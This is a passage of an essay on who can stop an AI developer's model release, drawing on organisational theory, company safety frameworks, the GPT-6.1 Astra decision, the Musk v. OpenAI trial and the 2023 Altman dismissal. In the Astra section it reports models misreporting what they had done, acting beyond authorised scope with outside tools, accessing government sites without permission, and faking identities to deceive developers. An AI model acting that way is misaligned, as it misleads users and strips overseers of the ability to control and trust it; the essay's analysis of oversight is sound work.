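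In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), March and Richard Cyert added that firms can live with inconsistent goals by attending to them at different times. A developer might promise its safety team a thorough round of tests in the spring and promise an investor a launch in the summer, and the conflict would become visible only if the tests overran.

If March is right, a company's policies come out of pressure from investors and employees, so it seems odd to call those groups rivals. But a coalition can also agree on rules in advance and expect its members to keep them. A safety framework is useful largely because people commit to it before they have a profitable model that they are strongly tempted to launch. March's view does not excuse someone who accepted the framework and then works around it when it becomes inconvenient.

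Aghion and Tirole explain how subordinates can prevail without bargaining or threats. In their model, a principal, such as a board of directors, has the formal right to choose a project, and an agent, such as a manager, investigates the options. The projects all look alike until somebody studies them, and some are bad enough that nobody would pick one blindly.

The principal learns the facts with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal knows the facts, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent knows them, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it because choosing another without information might turn out worse. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e.

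Suppose a board meets a few times a year and has E = 0.2, while the managers work on the model every day and have e = 0.9.

| Who knows the facts | Probability | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Managers only | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Managers, with the board's approval |
| Both | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | Board |
| Board only | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | Board |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | Nobody, and no project goes ahead |

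The managers have real authority 72 per cent of the time, although the board holds every formal right. The right to decide matters only when both sides know the facts, because only then could one overrule the other. Suppose the two sides favour the same project half the time. The board then gets its favourite in 56 per cent of cases (0.20 plus half of 0.72). If it handed its right to the managers, it would still get its favourite in 47 per cent (half of 0.90, plus 0.02), so with these numbers, keeping the right raises the board's chance by nine percentage points.

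That calculation holds everyone's effort fixed, but effort changes in the full model. When the board studies proposals more closely, managers expect to lose more often and investigate less. They may also keep useful information from the board. In the simplest version of the model, managers gain from making the board better informed only if the chance that the board's favourite proposal suits them exceeds e. Here that chance is 0.5 and e is 0.9, so they do better by withholding information. This is a fairly strong argument for giving a safety body its own sources of information.

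Aghion and Tirole found that real authority also shifts to subordinates when superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when subordinates have several superiors. A review board with two days to read a long report while a competitor prepares its own launch is probably both overloaded and pressed for time.

A safety board can do better than the 0.72 figure, which depends on the board preferring an unexamined proposal to doing nothing. A board concerned with safety may well prefer doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that if one of the options would leave the principal worse off than no project, she can withhold approval until the agent gives her evidence that rules it out. A developer's board could likewise block a release until the managers show that the model is safe enough, but this works only if the board can check the evidence.

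Their model also describes a search for good projects, where nobody knows beforehand which choice is wrong. They contrast this with auditing for known offences such as embezzlement, where closer supervision makes people behave better. A safety framework with test thresholds fixed in advance makes a release decision more like an audit, so stricter checking should help. But nobody can write a threshold for a danger they haven't thought of, so for those dangers the board still depends on what its managers notice and choose to report.

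The board in this example approves what the managers propose. Nobody disobeys the board, so the managers are not a rival authority, even at 72 per cent. This means a safety body can be nearly powerless without having any rivals.

### Four kinds of unwritten rule

A company also has unwritten rules about what people may say in a meeting or how long a review should take. Some of them help the written rules work. In *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, Helmke and Levitsky (2004) define informal institutions as shared rules that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels. They sort them into four types, based on whether the formal rules are effective and whether the informal rule leads to a similar result. The political examples below come from their 2003 working paper of the same title, where the second criterion is whether people's goals are compatible with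 the formal rules. The company examples are hypothetical.

| Type | Formal rules | Result of the informal rule | Example from politics | Possible example in a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | Effective | Similar | US senators' customs of courtesy and specialisation | Engineers expect one another to mention odd test results early, though no procedure requires it |
| Accommodating | Effective | Different | The Dutch practice of not fully enforcing the criminal law on soft drugs | Teams learn to split an update into parts too small to trigger a review |
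| Competing | Ineffective | Different | Ghanaian civil servants expected to lose standing if they put office rules above duties to kin | Colleagues shun anyone who holds up a launch by insisting on a required test |
| Substitutive | Ineffective | Similar | Peruvian peasants organised patrols when the army left | Researchers test models themselves because the official reviewers never meet |

Only the competing type plainly conflicts with the formal rule, because following one means breaking the other. The accommodating type may be harder to detect in a developer, since everyone follows the letter of the framework while defeating its purpose.

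An institution can belong to more than one type. The Congolese government sees M23's courts as competing institutions, while the movement defends them as substitutes. Researchers who test models unofficially could be in a similar position. They fill a gap while the official reviewers do nothing, but if the reviewers start work and reach a different verdict, colleagues have to decide which verdict to follow.

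Helmke and Levitsky observed that substitutes tend to fade as formal institutions grow stronger. Mexican politicians, for example, relied less on private deals to settle election disputes once the electoral courts became credible. Similarly, unofficial testing at a company was probably a substitute if it declines once the official reviewers do their job, but it may have become a rival if people still prefer its verdict.

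Helmke and Levitsky also warned that a weak formal rule doesn't imply a rival informal one, because people sometimes ignore a rule without following another in its place. They counted something as an informal institution only if breaking it brought some outside penalty. In an example they borrowed from the political scientist Daniel Brinks, people take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm, but men take off their hats in church because others would disapprove if they didn't. Engineers who skip a safety test because they are busy are like the diners. If their colleagues punish anyone who runs the test, skipping it is an informal rule.

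### A test for a rival authority

A group counts as a rival authority in a company if it has its own claim to legitimacy, it can impose consequences on those who defy it, and people obey it over the formal decision when the two conflict.

The claim to legitimacy must rest on something other than the decision in dispute. Engineers may appeal to their expertise or to the company's founding mission, and an investor may appeal to ownership. Someone who steals a model has no such claim, and neither does a manager who secretly skips a test. Defiance might lead to a mass resignation, a loss of funding or a ruined reputation. The last criterion concerns behaviour, so only an actual conflict can show whether a group meets it.

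An observer can check the first two parts before any dispute begins, which partly avoids the problem of hindsight in the Buganda case. The observer can list the groups in a developer that have a claim and the means to enforce it, then wait to see which of them people obey. Some groups may never try to override a safety decision, and others may try and fail.

A critic has a claim but can do little to penalize a company that ignores it. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to the government about Fable 5 were critics, and so is a professor who publishes an attack on a developer's safety tests. They may be right, and may eventually change people's minds, but no one at the company has to choose between obeying them and obeying the board.

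A lobby tries to get the formal body to decide differently. Staff who petition a review board for an earlier launch are lobbying, and so is an investor who sends the board a forecast of lost sales. If the board finds their reasons convincing and changes its decision, it has exercised its authority.

The holder of a formal veto can stop a decision while acting within the rules. A director with a contractual right to block a release has such a veto, and the Commerce Department in effect had one in June 2026. People who follow the veto are obeying the formal decision, because under the rules that decision is not complete without the veto holder's consent.

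The hardest distinction to draw is between a lobby and a rival, because a board that gives in to a threat often votes to reverse itself, and the records then show no conflict between the formal decision and what people did. The distinction depends on why the board changed course. If staff brought it a new test result, they persuaded it. If half of them were about to leave and nothing new had come to light about the model, the board kept its formal authority but the staff had the real authority. It is reasonable to count them as a rival, since people were already acting on their claim before the board adopted it.

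Boards seldom publish their reasons, so outsiders usually have to use the timing of a decision and members' later statements to judge whether the board was persuaded or gave in to a threat. Both are imperfect evidence, because a board may honestly change its mind within a day, and members who gave in have some reason to say they were persuaded.

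## Who can stop a model's release, and can company leaders avoid them?

A rival authority overrides a formal decision, so the concept applies to a developer only if someone there has the formal right to make one. At the largest developers, it is hard to find out who has that right. Staff assess a new model, executives decide whether to release it, and directors may be able to intervene. The companies publish a fair amount about their tests but much less about what happens when these groups disagree.

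### OpenAI's safety bodies

OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and a major investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. The board could block a release only if the companies waited for its approval, and Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without waiting. OpenAI later gave the main oversight role to its own directors.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the chair would be Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sat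 on the committee but left it that year.

OpenAI gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The wording doesn't make clear whether the committee can act alone. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a panel that can halt a release, but Kolter told O'Brien that its members could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Executives can in principle refuse a request, though they would probably hesitate to refuse one from directors.

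The committee relies heavily on information from the people it oversees. Company leadership briefs it on the safety tests for each major release, and it receives regular reports on current and future models. It also meets representatives of the safety and security teams, which gives it a second source, but these representatives work for the executives and may be reluctant to contradict them in front of a director.

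OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware each reached an agreement with OpenAI after reviewing its plans for a year. O'Brien reports that OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. The agreement with California lets him attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer and see the AI safety information that board receives.

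Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. They may still have made it riskier for OpenAI to ignore the committee, because OpenAI could revise the policy it announced in 2024, but it made the 2025 commitments to two state officials who can take companies to court. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff, but he thought the commitments might have no effect in practice.

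The committee is now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and oversees safety practices across the organisation. In September 2026 the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the board and the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

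Christiano may contribute most by recognizing when something is missing from a test report. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he should raise the chance that the committee learns the facts for itself. He has less formal power than his title suggests, because he has no vote on the company's board. Bret Taylor also chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's, so if the Foundation ever had to force a decision on the company, he would be on both sides of the dispute.

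The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, sits below the directors. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company does not deploy a model until its remaining risk is acceptable, adding safeguards if necessary. The group's recommendations inform the company's written justification for accepting a risk, but they are not binding. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override them.

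The rules for changing this framework also favour management. Executives, the advisory group and several senior officers may propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. Important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for the company's models in the European Union. The framework describes the purpose of this step as "oversight" and does not mention approval. In 2024 OpenAI planned a combined safety and security framework that the committee would approve. The two may be different documents, but the committee has less power to refuse under the newer wording.

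Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the committee may discuss security flaws, but it also keeps people outside OpenAI from knowing whether the committee has ever delayed a bad launch or even objected to one.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

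The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, left decisions about releasing models to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, both insiders. They had to inform the board, and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects most of its members. The company has since adopted version 3.0, which the Future of Life Institute criticised for retreating from earlier pledges to pause. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5 over fears about cybersecurity, which shows that the company can limit a release, but not that anyone could have imposed the limit on an unwilling chief executive.

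Google DeepMind has several internal councils that review safety questions, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which of them, if any, could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. The institute recommended that the company make clear who decides, appoint an executive risk officer and submit to independent audits. Google DeepMind may have an informal arrangement that works well, but any such arrangement has not yet been tested publicly, and someone who disagreed with a launch might not know whom to ask to stop it.

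The institute credited Meta's published safety framework with describing risks in more detail than before, but found no mechanism for auditing whether the company follows it. It also considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. xAI has risk thresholds but no procedure that connects crossing one to a decision about deployment, so an xAI executive who released a model above a threshold would not be overriding anybody.

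| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can do | What it relies on | Known use of its power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Management | Recommend; executives can override it | Company tests and outside experts | Not public |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Delay a release, with the full board | Briefings by executives and contact with safety staff | Kolter would not say |
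| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) | The company | Approve a release jointly with the chief executive | Staff assessments | Mythos 5 was restricted, but the officer's part is not public |
| Google DeepMind's internal councils | Management | Review safety; power to overrule executives unclear | Staff assessments | Not public |

For governance and accountability, the institute's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades partly measure openness, because the panel used public documents and a company survey, which xAI did not return. A firm with good procedures would score badly if it did not disclose them. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its more specific findings are probably more useful than the grades, because a company could refute them by naming the person or body with the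 power to stop a release.

Most of these arrangements concern public release, but a model can do harm before then. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks of a model getting around oversight. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before employees use a model widely. Even a committee that could block any launch could act too late if an unreleased model had already gained access to outside systems.

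### How OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

The best-documented case of a developer stopping the release of its own model came in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan because of concerns that researchers raised during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed this the same day.

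The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did poorly on tests of alignment, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also had a problem with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pressing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

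These faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) to correct an invoice, and it also logs into a supplier's system and changes the order. If it reports this honestly, the user can undo the change. If it says it changed only the invoice, the user may not learn about the order until the wrong goods arrive.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI has said little publicly about what standard the model had to meet. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with the decision and compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he noted that the published information did not show how likely this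 model was to cause harm.

The published framework doesn't settle the matter either. It covers only severe harms, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI describes the framework's three tiers for loss of control, which includes deception and unauthorised action, as exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself. Whoever stopped GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have relied more on judgement than on a written limit. That judgement looks sensible here, but it is easier to talk people out of a judgement than out of a written limit.

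It is not publicly known who made the decision. Jain explained it, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the concerns to researchers and the decision to OpenAI. Jain's team may have persuaded the executives, the executives may have accepted a recommendation against release from the Safety Advisory Group, or the Safety and Security Committee may have insisted on a delay. Only the last would show that a body above management can stop a launch that management wants.

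Fazl Barez of Oxford University made a similar point to the Science Media Centre. He welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it, and independent oversight so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

The company may have had several motives. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A launch that went wrong that month would therefore have been unusually embarrassing.

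Withholding the model was also expensive, which counts against the theory that OpenAI did it for publicity. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Talk of safety problems also seemed to make investors nervous. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but calls it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one making it, since its competitors might respond differently to the same test results.

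OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. The earlier GPT-6 Astra was already public. On the day OpenAI shelved the new version, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and had created fake identities to deceive software developers. Stopping a release is apparently easier than withdrawing a model that people already use.

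### The case that leaders are the main weakness

Even if all of this is true, rival authorities may have little to do with the weakness of safety bodies. These bodies may be weak because the executives they are supposed to restrain can ignore them, mislead them or rewrite their rules. In that case, they would still be weak if employees and investors had no influence.

OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and the directors who might correct them rely on them for briefings. Google DeepMind has not made clear who could stop its executives. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". A company's leaders normally have to approve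 such a change, whoever suggested it.

Executives can also change who does the safety work. Rosie Campbell, who worked on an OpenAI team that studied the risks of highly capable AI, testified in May 2026 that she learned in late 2024 that the company would dissolve the team. OpenAI was also to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Campbell could have looked for another job inside the company but left because she saw none that would let her continue the work. Reorganising teams breaks no safety rule, but a committee that relies on safety staff for information learns less when there are fewer of them.

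A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much a body with full legal powers can lose this way. Suppose a committee will always block a model it knows to be dangerous, and the executives always know which models are dangerous. They submit a dangerous model for review with probability s. The committee discovers the danger from its own sources with probability E. If it doesn't, the executives' briefing conceals the danger with probability m. The chance that the committee stops the model is

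s × [E + (1 − E)(1 − m)]

With s = 0.9, E = 0.2 and m = 0.5, the result is 0.54, so the committee misses nearly half of the dangerous models even though everyone obeys its orders. Its veto is already absolute, so strengthening it would not help. If better sources of its own raised E to 0.6, the committee would stop 72 per cent of dangerous models. The example assumes that no employee threatens to resign and no investor threatens to withhold money.

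The formula also distinguishes two kinds of dishonesty. An executive who hides a bad test result raises m, but a committee with its own experts may catch it. If the executive instead persuades colleagues that a model needs no review, s falls and the committee's experts may never see the model. The second kind was at issue when Altman's conduct came up in court.

### Testimony about Altman, and what the verdict decided

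Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started xAI, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning the organisation's charitable mission, and accused Microsoft of aiding them. At the trial, which lasted about three weeks in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, witnesses testified under oath about safety decisions that would otherwise have stayed private.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo also used accusations from former insiders to attack Altman's honesty. According to Molo, as reported in KTVU's *Live updates*, former chief technology officer Mira Murati, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had accused Altman of being dishonest and of lying about OpenAI's safety processes and dealings. This is an opposing lawyer's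 summary, and the judge told jurors that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts.

In a recorded deposition, McCauley said the board's worries about Altman included resistance to oversight, lying, and concerns that senior leaders had raised. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She had once believed that OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors, but that structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

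David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired at $1,500 an hour, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed that Molo's account was true and was not there to decide whether it was. His conclusion seems right, because executives will learn that reviews are optional if the board forgives a skipped one whenever nothing bad follows.

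Altman denied deceiving the board. He said he felt bad about "misunderstandings", and described a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." He also called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI argued that Musk had known about its plans for a for-profit arm, waited too long to sue, and wanted to hurt a competitor to xAI.

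Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified for the defence that, in his experience, the company had not put profit ahead of safety. He said about 200 people there worked on safety. His role makes his testimony important, but he joined the board in August 2024, well after the events that the former directors described. His account and theirs may both be right for the periods they cover.

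On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had misstated the need for a review, or whether OpenAI had put profit before safety. The verdict neither clears Altman of those charges nor confirms the testimony against him.

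The allegations concern one company in 2023. If they are all true, they show how an executive could avoid a safety body, and they fit the concern about briefings, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI's leaders either agreed to give up a launch because of what researchers had found, or someone was able to make them.

Altman's dismissal and return in 2023 also count against the claim that outside groups make no difference. When the directors stopped trusting him, they used their strongest formal power and dismissed him, but he was back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If the reports were accurate, Altman needed the employees to defeat the board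 because he had just lost the powers of his office. Leadership and rival authority are therefore not entirely separate explanations, since an executive who is losing to a safety body may look for allies outside the formal rules.

Investors and competitors can also influence executives' decisions. A chief executive who shortens a review because a competitor is about to launch has made a leadership decision, but might have decided differently without the competitor. The leadership explanation is most convincing when executives avoided review despite having plenty of time and facing no outside pressure. Little of the public evidence is detailed enough to identify such cases.

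### Rivalry, or a ruler disregarding the rules?

Executives are not rival authorities when they use a power that the rules give them. This applies to OpenAI's leaders when they override the Safety Advisory Group. It also applies to the leaders who withdrew pledges to pause, if they followed the proper procedure for changing those pledges.

Falsely telling colleagues that a model needs no review would be different, since no rule gives an executive the right to do that. But it isn't rivalry in the full sense either, because employees who launched the model on that basis would believe they were following the safety body's rules, not choosing the executive's authority over the safety body's. A closer parallel is a president who keeps a constitutional court but falsely tells officials that a case is outside its jurisdiction. The officials then bypass the court without knowing that it should have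 heard the case.

Such deception can later become rivalry. Suppose the safety body learns of it and orders the company to withdraw the model, but the chief executive refuses, appeals to the company's mission, and persuades the engineers to keep the model running. The chief executive is then claiming a legitimacy that competes with the safety body's, and the engineers are acting on that claim.

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind has a rule that would prevent an executive from launching a model over a council's objections. If nobody has said who can stop a launch, the executive might be using a legitimate power or claiming one they were never given. xAI does not link its thresholds to its releases, so its leaders have no formal decision to override.

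The remedies for the two problems conflict. A company that fears rival authorities might centralise its decisions, restrict who sees test results, and make it harder for staff to organise against a ruling. Those steps would make a dishonest executive more powerful, because they restrain the people most likely to notice a missing review. OpenAI researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and a committee that heard only from management might not have learned of them.

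If leaders disregard the rules, the safety body needs sources of information that they do not control. It could employ its own testers, as Calvin's remark about staff implies, and have the right to speak to safety researchers without a manager present. Every model above a certain size could go to the body for review automatically, so that no executive decides whether a review is necessary. Outside auditors could compare the list of launched models with the list of reviews, which would catch an omission of the kind Molo alleged.

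None of this works unless someone can act on what the safety body finds. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company, so its directors should be able to replace executives who defy the committee, although the events of 2023 make that seem less certain. The law can add a penalty that applies whether or not the board is willing to act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and a developer can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework. But the law at least gives someone outside the company a reason to check whether its leaders followed their own rules.

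## Do employees weaken safety decisions or strengthen them?

OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023, and by the following Tuesday night he was chief executive again. Nearly all the company's employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The episode is the best evidence that staff can defeat the people who oversee an AI developer. But many employees who have since spoken publicly have asked their companies to be more careful, so the same workforce might support one safety decision and undermine another.

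### Five days in November 2023

The complaints that led to the dismissal came from senior managers. By some accounts, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, passed screenshots and other records of Altman's conduct to Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who was also a director. Sutskever took his concerns to the board in a 52-page memo, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that did not favour safe artificial general intelligence, or AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra. (AGI is AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work.)

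Helen Toner, a director who worked at Georgetown University, testified that the board acted because of a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than for any single reason (Fortune, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog of the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), reports that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little.

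On Thursday 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that night. GeekWire, which reconstructed the weekend from court exhibits, reports that she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his dismissal. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on its board.

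The directors announced Altman's dismissal at noon on Friday, California time. The reason they gave publicly was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he quit the company a few hours later. By that night the head of research and a few other researchers had resigned too.

On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that taking on the whole team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested OpenAI shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged a higher figure, an offer of up to $29 billion.

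By Sunday, Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and other investors were working to bring Altman back (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*). Altman went back to the company's headquarters, but the directors refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. They called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". That night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

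The staff letter appeared on Monday. Its signers threatened to join the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Reports of how many people signed differ mostly because the number kept growing. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported 738 by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the best dated total, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) by the end of that day. Field's figure of "more than 750" has no exact date and probably includes people who signed later.

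Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever, who had publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, also signed. That left three directors opposed to Altman's return. Someone with direct knowledge of the negotiations told The Irish Times that the board was prepared to find out whether employees would really quit.

On Tuesday the argument moved on to who would sit on the new board. Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed 14 candidates by text message, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Altman then proposed a board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers, a former US treasury secretary, was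 too "mercurial". Altman asked whether Microsoft could accept him, and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

OpenAI announced Altman's return that night, along with the three-man board he had proposed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board the following March.

Nadella testified at the trial that the directors could have ignored his suggestions, GeekWire reported. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors had formally appointed their successors. These statements can both be true, and Microsoft could still have had a good deal of real authority, because Altman was asking for its approval while he negotiated. Microsoft had no right to choose a director, but two candidates it opposed did not join the board.

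### Who served the mission?

Everyone involved claimed to be protecting OpenAI's mission, which was to make sure that AGI benefits humanity.

For the directors, that meant being able to supervise the company. McCauley said their job was to oversee the for-profit business, and they could not do it without trusting what its chief executive told them. They did not think the company had to survive in its existing form. According to Field and Lopatto's live blog (2026), they discussed merging with Anthropic during the crisis and making its head, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI. Toner called this an option worth considering among several difficult ones. The idea was defensible for directors with a duty to a mission, but most employees would probably have seen it as giving their company to a competitor.

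The letter's signers wrote that the way the board dismissed Altman had "undermined our mission and company" and that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. Murati testified that the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust.

Murati's position was awkward because her own complaints had helped persuade the board. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she didn't realize that she was the wind", and seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had mattered. In her deposition, Murati stood by her complaints but described them as entirely about management.

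Nadella also presented himself as trying to keep OpenAI intact. He testified that he feared employees would leave en masse, and that he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". He called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city", and denied demanding that they reinstate Altman. He was open about his interest in the outcome, saying that if people were going to leave, he wanted them to come to Microsoft rather than Google, Elon Musk or a new company of Altman's. When asked why none of his board candidates had a background in safety, he said he had not thought safety was the problem.

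By signing the letter, Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI, in effect threatened to move to Microsoft. The letter does not give her reason, but according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report, she told the jury that she signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about AI safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating.

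Her testimony changes how we can interpret the 747 signatures. Some signers admired Altman, some were probably worried about their jobs or shares, and at least one disliked the likely alternative. Outsiders therefore can't treat the total as a vote of confidence in him, let alone a vote against oversight.

The staff had some good reasons to distrust the process. The directors did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side before acting, and gave employees only a vague public statement. WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the board had acted within its discretion. But it also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. OpenAI's summary of the review said the directors expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems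 and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

According to the same summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. No model was awaiting release, and the directors were not trying to block one. But Sutskever's memo did mention safety, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the early use of GPT-4 in India, before the joint safety board had evaluated it, among the warning signs that led to the dismissal. The directors may have been defending their ability to make safety decisions later, since a board that cannot trust its briefings about management cannot rely on them to judge a dangerous model.

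### Why the threat to leave worked

A threat like this can lead a board to reverse a decision it still believes was right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose holding firm is worth 10 to the directors if the staff stay, because they keep both the company and their authority over it, and 0 if the staff leave, because there is nothing left to oversee. Reversing the decision is worth 4, because the company survives but the directors lose much of their power.

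If the staff leave with probability p, holding firm is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average, which is below 4 when p is above 0.6.

| Chance that staff leave | Average value of holding firm | Value of reversing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 4 | Hold firm |
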